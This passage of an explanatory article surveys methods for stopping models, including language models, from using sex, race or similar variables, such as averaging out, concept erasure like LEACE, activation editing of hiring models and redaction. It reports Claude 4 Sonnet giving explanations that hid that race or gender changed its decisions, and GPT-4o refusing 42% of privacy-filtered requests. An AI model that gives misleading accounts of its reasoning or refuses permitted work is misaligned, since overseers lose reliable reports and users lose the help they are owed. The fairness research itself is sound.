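Lindholm and colleagues describe several corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to every price or subtract it, though subtracting can make some prices negative. It can multiply all prices by the same factor, here 1.011. It can also change the weights. These don't have to match the real population, because any weights will stop the inputs from standing in for sex as long as they are the same for everyone. Counting women as 48.3% of policyholders instead of the actual 44.8% brings the total to exactly 112. When many sets of weights would give the right total, Lindholm and colleagues choose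 the one closest to the true shares.

A model that only ranks people needs neither of the first two corrections, because they leave the order unchanged.

### Someone has to collect the sensitive variable

Averaging out, unlike deletion, requires records of race or sex for everyone in the training data. New customers don't have to reveal anything, but an organisation that wants its model to ignore ethnicity must first find out the ethnicity of thousands of people. Preventing discrimination this way conflicts with another common aim of regulation, minimising the collection of personal data. Lindholm and colleagues consider incomplete records one of the most critical problems in practice, and give ethnicity as their example.

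Lin and Booth (2026) propose a method for cases where nobody has recorded the variable in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They assume that people belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical values of certain inputs, and estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. They then subtract from every input the part that these probabilities predict, and train the model on what is left. During training, they also limit or penalize any remaining link between the model's predictions and the estimated groups.

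The first step is weak because a program that sorts people by their inputs will find whatever groups fit those inputs best, and these may be age or income groups instead of ethnic ones. Nobody can check which groups it found unless ethnicity is recorded for at least some people. It would probably be safer to use a smaller sample of people who agree to state their ethnicity, provided they resemble the other customers.

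### Combinations that rarely or never occur

To average out asthma for a patient with a prescription, the model must estimate what that patient's risk would be without asthma. In the imaginary hospital, 90% of the averaged prediction for prescription holders comes from the 450 non-asthmatics with prescriptions. The averaged prediction is therefore less certain than the prediction made after deleting asthma, which uses all 1,350 prescription holders. The standard error is 1.4 points instead of 0.7. If only nine non-asthmatics had a prescription, one more or one fewer death among them would change the prediction for all prescription holders by 10 points.

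Some combinations cannot occur. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records which kind of college a customer attended, and one possible answer is "girls' college". The average requires a price for men who went to a girls' college, but no such men exist. The insurer could put all the weight on women for every customer, but this fails if "boys' college" is also a possible answer. It could drop the college variable, but would lose whatever else that variable predicts. Or it could assume that sex has the same effect at every kind of college, which it cannot check with any data.

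Flexible models make such assumptions without anyone choosing them, because they return a number for any combination of inputs, including impossible ones. Chest X-rays are an extreme case. A neural network can detect a patient's sex almost perfectly from the image, so a separate entry for sex adds little information, and training may leave that entry with hardly any influence. In that case, averaging over the entry's two values changes almost nothing, and the network still uses the sex it detects in the image.

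## Can the variable be erased inside a neural network?

Averaging out the entry for sex does not stop a network from detecting sex in the X-ray itself. Removing that information requires changing the numbers inside the network.

A neural network processes an image or a text in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called the internal representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three networks that each turn a chest X-ray into 768 numbers. No single number records sex or race. A network usually encodes such an attribute as a pattern across many numbers, and each number also takes part in other patterns, so nobody can remove the attribute just by setting one number to zero.

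Researchers check whether a representation encodes the attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the representation. Concept erasure changes the representation so that a probe can no longer predict the attribute. The rest of the network, or a new model, then uses the changed representation.

### Training against an adversary

Networks encode sensitive variables even when they don't help with the task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the tweet author's race, gender or age did not help with the prediction. Probes could still predict all three from the representation.

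They then tried to prevent this with an adversary, a second classifier that predicts race from the representation while the network is still training. Training improves the adversary's guesses as usual, but it adjusts the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, to make those guesses worse. The encoder minimises

task error − λ · adversary's error,

where λ sets how much weight race removal gets. In practice, the program computes how the encoder would have to change to help the adversary, then reverses the sign. Researchers call this gradient reversal.

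The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance in this data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design on the same tweets:

| Task | Sensitive variable | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
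| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On tweets the encoder had never processed, the new probe predicted race from the mood network with 59.7% accuracy. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so race was unusually easy to predict from this text. But the gap between the adversary and the new probe also appeared for gender and age.

The adversary must adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the new probe trains on a fixed one. An adversary's failure therefore shows only that this one classifier cannot predict race at that point in training. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rarer words appeared in the tweets for which the probes consistently identified the writer's race. Training may have adjusted the representations of these words too seldom to remove their association with race.

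Stronger adversaries helped only partly. With five adversaries at once, the probe's accuracy at predicting race in the mood task fell to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the task.

### Removing one direction

A simpler approach edits the representation after training. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) applied it to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a rough gender direction. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, then w · g measures how far the word w lies along it, and

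w − (w · g)g

is the same vector with that component removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and also made these words equally close to both members of pairs like "he" and "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender association remained in the edited vectors. They took the 500 words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association, then used a program to sort their edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. In another test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gender-associated words, and it correctly classified 89% of 4,000 others. The classifier was even more accurate, at 97%, on vectors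 from a method that moves gender into a single number during training so that users can drop that number.

The edit changes how close "nurse" is to "he" and "she", but hardly changes how close it is to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These words still form a group, so a model that screens résumés could learn a bias against the whole group from a few examples. These tests measure stereotypes attached to words, not the sex of any person, but the edit has the same weakness as deleting a single column.

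### Removing directions until the probe fails

If removing one direction is not enough, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can remove more. The method, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until a new probe can no longer predict the variable.

However, a probe uses any feature that improves its predictions, including features of the task. Imagine a network that represents each biography by two numbers. The first is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the biographies are of nurses and half are of surgeons, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Real gender signals are noisier than this, so a probe for gender would also give some weight to profession. Suppose its weights are 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender.

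Removing that direction changes the first number from 1 to 0.16 for female nurses and to 1.12 for male nurses. This makes a classifier that reads only the first number unfair, because it previously gave all nurses the same score for being nurses and now gives women a much lower score than men.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe can mix in task features in this way even when the gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features also separate the cases nearest the probe's boundary, because using them widens the margin between the groups.

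They tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the unwanted variable, so a good method should have left them unchanged. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the unwanted variable was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever this variable was correlated with the correct answer, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Two classifiers of tweets, with gender and race as the unwanted variables, fell below 60% accuracy. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because on an artificial dataset the classifier had already come to depend on the unwanted variable by the time its accuracy began to drop. Changing that variable then shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored it.

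Adversarial training reduced the sentence classifier's dependence on negation words without eliminating it, made no significant difference on the tweets, and introduced a dependence on negation into a classifier that had none. Kumar and colleagues suggest routinely testing a removal method on a model known not to use the variable before trusting the method.

### Making the groups' averages equal

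Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition for when linear probes fail. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. For two groups, with r for the representation, this means

E[r | d=1] = E[r | d=0].

Part of the proof is short. If the two groups' averages are equal, any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. The error functions normally used in training are convex, so replacing each group's scores with their average never increases the expected error. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the probe. If the averages differ, a probe can improve on the constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference.

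The condition also shows how to erase the variable without repeated probing. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, fits a linear regression that predicts d from the representation. Call its prediction d̂. When d has two values, the method then replaces each number rᵢ in the representation by

rᵢ − [Cov(rᵢ, d̂) / Var(d̂)] · (d̂ − average of d̂).

In other words, it subtracts from each number the part that d̂ predicts. Like averaging out, it requires d for the people in the fitting data but not for anyone new.

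Many edits would make the averages equal, but Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance. Suppose d is 1 or −1, the first number in a representation is unrelated to d, and the second is the first plus d. Setting the second number to zero would erase both d and the copy of the first number that was added to it. LEACE subtracts only d. If the first number is also 1 or −1, that change is half as large by the same measure.

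For the nurses and surgeons, d̂ is simply the second number, and its covariance with the first is 0.6. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.6 from the first number for women, adds 0.6 for men, and sets the second to zero:

| Person | Share of people | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
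| Male surgeon | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The first number now averages zero for both women and men. Deleting only the second number would not have achieved this, because profession would still have been correlated with gender.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT's internal representations of short biographies. Afterwards, linear probes could predict gender no better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured how often the classifier correctly identified the women and the men in each profession. The typical gap between the two rates fell from 20 percentage points to 8.

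LEACE also does less damage than INLP. In a test on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representation. INLP removed 360, and probes still beat the baseline.

### What equal averages leave in place

Anyone who knows how the table works can still identify every woman in it, because her first number is either 0.4 or −1.6. A neural network or a decision tree can use this pattern, but a linear probe trained in the usual way can't, because the two groups have equal averages and the probe's best fit is to make the same guess for everyone.

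He and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. They ran LEACE on photographs of celebrities, using four networks and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the one to erase. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attribute had an average AUC between 0.54 and 0.55, while small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence of privacy.

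A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they might recover information that a linear probe can't read at an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues propose applying LEACE to every layer in order, fitting each edit to the representations that the earlier edits produce. When they erased parts of speech this way from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, its error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model clearly depended on the erased information, but the test doesn't show whether the method would remove the effect of race on a hiring decision.

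Equal averages can also hide differences among people with the same task label. In the table, every male nurse has 1.6 and every female nurse 0.4, so once we know that someone is a nurse, even a linear probe can tell their gender. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Let w be the task label and

β = P(w=1 | d=1) − P(w=1 | d=0).

Suppose a linear score averages s points higher for w = 1 than for w = 0 in both groups. If the two groups have the same overall average, then among people with the same label, the group with d = 1 must average β · s points lower. Here β is 0.6 and s is 2, which gives the 1.2-point difference between male and female nurses. If β isn't zero, an edit can hide d from linear probes both overall and within each label only if it also removes the linear signal for the task.

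This probably explains another result from the BERT biographies. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap in recognition rates went back up from 8 to 16 points. The retrained classifier could use the gender information that remained. As with a readable model, retraining after an edit can restore much of the effect.

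He and colleagues measured the cost on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive variable was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis:

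| AUC for one of the networks | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The variant protects patients about as well and loses much less accuracy. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, it would keep the first number and replace the second with its average for the person's profession, 0.6 for nurses and −0.6 for surgeons. The representation would then reveal nothing about gender beyond what the profession reveals, but women and men would have different averages. Each test set from the hospital data contained only 34 patients with a tube and no collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, the variant's advantage appeared mainly when the two attributes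 were strongly correlated.

An older method subtracts from each X-ray's numbers the part that can be predicted from whether the patient has a chest tube. In He and colleagues' test, this made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

A related method, SPLINCE, erases the variable overall while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label, but the same conflict remains. When He and colleagues retrained linear classifiers on the X-ray data, SPLINCE's results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

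Choosing between the two kinds of erasure amounts to the same choice between targets discussed earlier. If a representation contained no information about d, every model built on it would satisfy demographic parity, because its average prediction would be the same for each group. Erasure within each label is the better choice for someone who accepts that men and women apply for different jobs, or that tubes are more common in patients with collapsed lungs.

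### Erasing nonlinear patterns

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. Their method looks for a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, not just their averages. Another method, Obliviator, converts the representation into a large set of nonlinear features and repeatedly removes the directions that best predict the attribute. Such edits can push a representation far from anything the network normally produces. *MANCE* (2026) supplements existing methods by restricting each edit to changes that resemble natural representations, and reports less damage to other information.

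Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two networks together in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder compresses the original representation into a new one, and a decoder learns to rebuild the original from the new representation and the sensitive variable. Since the decoder receives the variable separately, the new representation doesn't need to contain it. A penalty on any statistical dependence between the new representation and the variable, including nonlinear dependence, discourages the encoder from including the variable anyway.

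The paper proves that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the new representation is independent of the sensitive variable, then no probe of any kind can read the variable and nothing else is lost. In a test on BERT's representations of biographies, when erasure had reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, close to chance, a classifier still predicted profession correctly for about 74% of people. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator was also given the professions during erasure.

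The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the sensitive variable. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, and it is false in nearly every case where deletion fails. If most nurses are women, profession carries information about gender, so no method can keep all the information about profession while removing all the information about gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore describes the aim as removing nearly all information about the attribute, even if the representation becomes less useful. Simai and colleagues' simulations suggest that a slight dependence does little harm. Training also may not reach the ideal conditions. With a LLaMA model, the classifier still predicted profession with 81% accuracy, but gender could still be predicted with 63% accuracy.

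Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering the attribute without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Ordinary networks probably don't encrypt anything, but because an attribute can be hidden this way, the failure of several probes to find it doesn't prove that it is gone.

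### Editing a language model's hiring decisions

An employer may only need to stop race from affecting the decisions of one particular model, even if race is still readable inside it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this on language models that decide whether to interview a job applicant.

They used real information technology résumés and changed only the names, so that otherwise identical applicants appeared to be Black or white, male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple setting, these instructions seemed to work. Interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points for all four open models.

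The instructions stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for the model Mistral Small from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants, and the smaller gaps for gender favoured women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

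Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect it. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models. For each layer, they computed the average representation of texts about Black people and of texts about white people, and subtracted one from the other to get a race direction. They adjusted this for how much each number normally varies and scaled it to length 1. If u is the resulting direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' positions along it, the edit replaces each representation v by

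v − (v · u − b)u.

This edit puts every applicant at the midpoint between the groups. It was applied at every layer and every word, and the same was done for gender. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero is far from the values these models normally produce.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, but the edit still worked on real résumés and on prompts with different company details. It also reduced a gap caused by a proxy for race, which redacting names would not have done. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse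 over those from Georgetown and Emory. Editing the race direction removed most of this gap, even though they had found that direction without using any colleges.

The side effects were small for most of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model, but by 3.7 for the smaller one. In settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

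This success can be reconciled with the failures of direction removal in word vectors, because Gonen and Goldberg trained new classifiers to find the remaining gender information, whereas Karvonen and Marks left the rest of the model unchanged. If the model's later layers use race information mainly from one direction, removing that direction changes the decisions, even though a new probe might still find race elsewhere. Further training after the edit could undo this advantage, so anyone who does it should repeat the tests.

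An earlier attempt was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved the bias in two smaller language models by erasing a set of race-related directions, but the edit worked poorly on prompts with a different format. Karvonen and Marks' tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The tests measured how decisions respond to a name or a college, so they can't show whether the edit removes the influence of subtler proxies, such as writing style.

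The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it to the open models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually controls only the text it sends.

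## Does deleting words or documents work for language models?

An employer that can't edit a model's internal numbers can still redact the text it sends to the model, for example by removing the name and pronouns from a résumé. A hospital can likewise remove a diagnosis from a patient's notes. A company that trains its own language model can also filter the training data by leaving out whole documents. Filtering changes what the model learns and so can affect its output about everyone, whereas redaction changes only the text it is given about one person.

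### Guessing facts about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight facts about each of 520 Reddit users, such as age, sex, income and location, from the user's comments. The best model, GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess, with accuracy ranging from 63% for income to 98% for sex. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there.

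The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which replaced the places, people, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Redaction worked best on facts that the text stated outright. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the facts that human readers had found easiest, but only from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty.

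These figures probably overstate what a model can learn about a typical user. The researchers got the correct answers by reading the comments and counted only the facts they were fairly sure of, so users who had revealed nothing didn't lower the score. GPT-4 also only guessed facts about people and made no decisions about them.

### Judging people by their dialect

Redaction can't remove a clue that lies in a writer's grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, compared tweets in African American English with tweets in standard American English, some of which were translations of the first group. They asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to judge the writers, using prompts that didn't mention race.

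The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts, but they show that dialect alone could change a model's decision.

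An ordinary test for racism, which asks about race directly, would have missed this bias. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the most strongly associated adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". Training on human feedback had improved the answers about African Americans but had no clear effect on the judgements about the dialect.

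The problem persists in some later models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same translated tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and all three rated the standard version better on nearly every trait. The gaps usually widened when the models rated both versions of a tweet together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, although other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. This matters for hiring, where a model may compare applicants directly, but the researchers tested only ratings of tweets, not whether those ratings would change a hiring decision.

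### Résumés without names

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested both guesses and decisions. They had a language model write 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups.

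Language models could work out ethnicity and gender from these additions. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash as the researchers added one kind of clue at a time. The F1 score combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1.

| Clues in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
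| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages alone reveal ethnicity. The test did not show whether deleting only the languages would hide it, and other clues, such as volunteering at a mosque, might still reveal it. Several weaker clues together reveal gender, and deleting any one of them leaves the rest.

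The clues also changed decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with the plain résumé for the same job. Win rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the models scored résumés separately, the groups' chances of getting the top score for a job differed by 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest most often, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce these differences.

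Some of this preference may have nothing to do with ethnicity. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. The test also used strongly stereotyped clues, so real résumés probably reveal less. The test shows that removing names is not enough to make decisions independent of ethnicity and gender, but it does not measure how much discrimination applicants face.

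Removing a name from a résumé can also fail to remove its effect if a language model wrote the résumé, because the name given to the model can affect the wording. Many applicants now write their résumés this way. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 real German job profiles, each with 40 different names, and asked for résumés. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A logistic regression on the remaining words could still predict whether the name was a man's or a woman's, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for a Qwen model. German and Turkish names were almost indistinguishable, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

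The strongest clue to gender was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used *Fachmann*, which Leininger and colleagues had replaced with a form covering both sexes. The replacement hid the gendered ending but still differed from *Fachkraft*, so the text still showed which word the model had chosen. Replacing all these words with a single term would probably remove much of the signal. A simpler solution is to leave the name out when asking the model to write the résumé, so that it can't affect the wording. The researchers did not test whether the remaining clues change hiring decisions.

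### When removing the name does work

Redaction worked most clearly in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 Japanese résumés with men's and women's names. The models favoured women. Telling them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. The résumés signalled gender mainly through the name, so the models had little else to infer it from. Deletion is enough when, as here, the remaining inputs are almost independent of the sensitive variable.

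Redaction had a practical cost here, because GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when the researchers used a privacy filter to hide the names.

Real résumés contain other signals. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) added names, titles, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases to 2,484 anonymous résumés. The men's versions had phrases such as "technical lead" and the women's had phrases such as "people manager", while work history, education and skills were identical. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the men's versions.

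On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the names and the phrases separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The phrases accounted for the other 40% to 67%, roughly, which would have remained after redacting the names. Whether this is unfair depends on the phrases. If technical leads earn more than people managers, the model is partly using information about the job. But a preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" is harder to defend when both applicants have done the same work.

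Newer models may react less to obvious signals such as names. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models largely no longer favoured applicants by gender or race when matching them to jobs in the United States, but were still biased by educational background. Deleting names would therefore help little with these models, and it would not remove any effect of race that works through the applicant's choice of college.

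### Redacting patients' notes

The earlier study of clinical notes found that conventional classifiers can recover patients' race from redacted notes. Such information can affect a language model's medical judgement. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that changing a model's internal representation of a patient's race or gender altered its predictions of whether someone with anxiety was at risk of depression.

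How much redaction helps depends partly on the language of the notes. In French, adjectives and participles often reveal a patient's gender. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) asked models to guess patients' gender from French reports and found that they relied mainly on these grammatical markers and less on the patients' social circumstances. Neutralising the grammar therefore significantly reduced the stereotyped guesses. The test did not cover medical decisions.

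In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested decisions by asking five models and ten doctors to judge whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a doctor, or needed a test or referral. The researchers excluded cases in which gender mattered medically and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more emotional or more uncertain.

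To check that a rewrite had not changed the medical problem, one analysis used only the cases where most doctors gave the same answer before and after. On these cases, each model's accuracy, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, fell by 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) to 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), while the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. On the full set of cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every kind of rewrite, including the removal of gender.

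So redaction made the advice worse. This doesn't show that the models had inferred the missing gender, because GPT-4o may also have changed other wording. A hospital that redacts its notes should therefore test both whether the model still gives good advice on the redacted text and whether the advice differs between groups.

A note can also carry its writer's attitude to the patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on notes with identical medical facts and found that stigmatising language led them to recommend less comprehensive care. If doctors use such language more often about one group, it can act as a proxy for that group even after every mention of the group is deleted. Rewriting the note in neutral terms might help, but that requires more than deleting a list of words.

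*Calibrated?* (2026) argues against relying on removing identity from medical text, partly because a patient's social background can matter for care. It instead recommends models that give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. That is the better aim when a detail is relevant to some patients but not others, since redaction removes it for everyone.

Sometimes there is little effect to remove. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added race and sex labels to requests about 705 dental X-rays. The labels changed some of the advice from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the largest shift was less than 6% of one step on the rating scale, so leaving them out would barely change the average recommendation. The X-rays might still reveal race or sex, which this test could not detect.

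### A diagnosis that the model has memorised

Deleting a diagnosis from the text does not protect the patient if the model learned the diagnosis during training. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. They then gave it a few details about a patient and had it write a medical note. A second model checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

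When the prompt contained only age, sex, occupation and similar public facts, the notes revealed the diagnoses no better than chance. But when it contained the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, the notes could be used to identify patients who had had an abortion with an AUC of 0.91 and patients with HIV with an AUC of 0.82. Nearly 96% of the notes repeated passages from the patient's real records, though 36% of the repeated text was standard wording such as section headings.

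A name and an appointment date barely help predict HIV by themselves, so they are not proxies in the usual sense. They can instead prompt a model to recall a diagnosis it memorised from the patient's notes. To distinguish memorisation from inference, the researchers included similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. A developer can prevent memorisation by leaving a patient's notes out of training, but this does not stop a model from inferring a diagnosis from the patient's current medication. The risk in this test was unusually high because every patient in the training data had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses.

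### Piecing together a withheld fact

A language model can still learn a fact when the documents that state it are left out of training, if the other documents contain enough hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested this by training language models further on documents that never stated the fact. In one test, the documents gave only distances between an unnamed city and other cities. After this training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning.

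The distances are an example of redundant encoding. A city about 340 kilometres from London could be anywhere on a circle. A second distance, 880 kilometres from Berlin, leaves two points, and a third, 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, leaves only Paris. No single document identifies the city, so a filter that searches for "Paris" would find nothing to remove.

In other tests, a model could identify whether a coin was biased from training data that gave only the results of individual flips, and could produce the formula connecting pairs of numbers from data that gave only the pairs. These tests show that a model can reconstruct a withheld fact, but they don't show that it usually will. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. The hints were also concentrated in a small, purpose-made dataset, whereas hints about a real secret may be rare and mixed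 with false ones.

### Knowledge that filtering can remove

Filtering does work for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from training data and trained language models from scratch on the rest. These models had much less knowledge of the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated tasks. Restoring the knowledge through further training on such documents took considerable effort. However, the models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt.

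This result is compatible with the failures of deletion because a laboratory procedure is harder to infer from the remaining data than an attribute such as sex. A procedure consists of many details, most of which appear in few documents and don't follow from anything else. Suppose it has 20 steps, and the remaining documents let a model guess each one correctly 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the model gets all 20 right only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For sex, a single guess with 90% accuracy preserves most of the variable's effect.

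Traces of a person's sex also appear throughout text. To keep a model from learning anything about sex, a developer would have to remove names, pronouns, family relationships and much of what people write about work, clothes and health, which would leave hardly any text. The unnamed city falls between these extremes because its identity is a single fact that can be inferred from many distances.

Filtering for prejudice has a similar limit. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers' filters remove openly racist text, and with it much of the open prejudice a model would have learned. Those filters do not screen for prejudice about dialect, so the model still learns it. A developer could also remove texts that mock African American English, but each ordinary text in which the dialect appears together with poverty or crime would still slightly strengthen the association between them.

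### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

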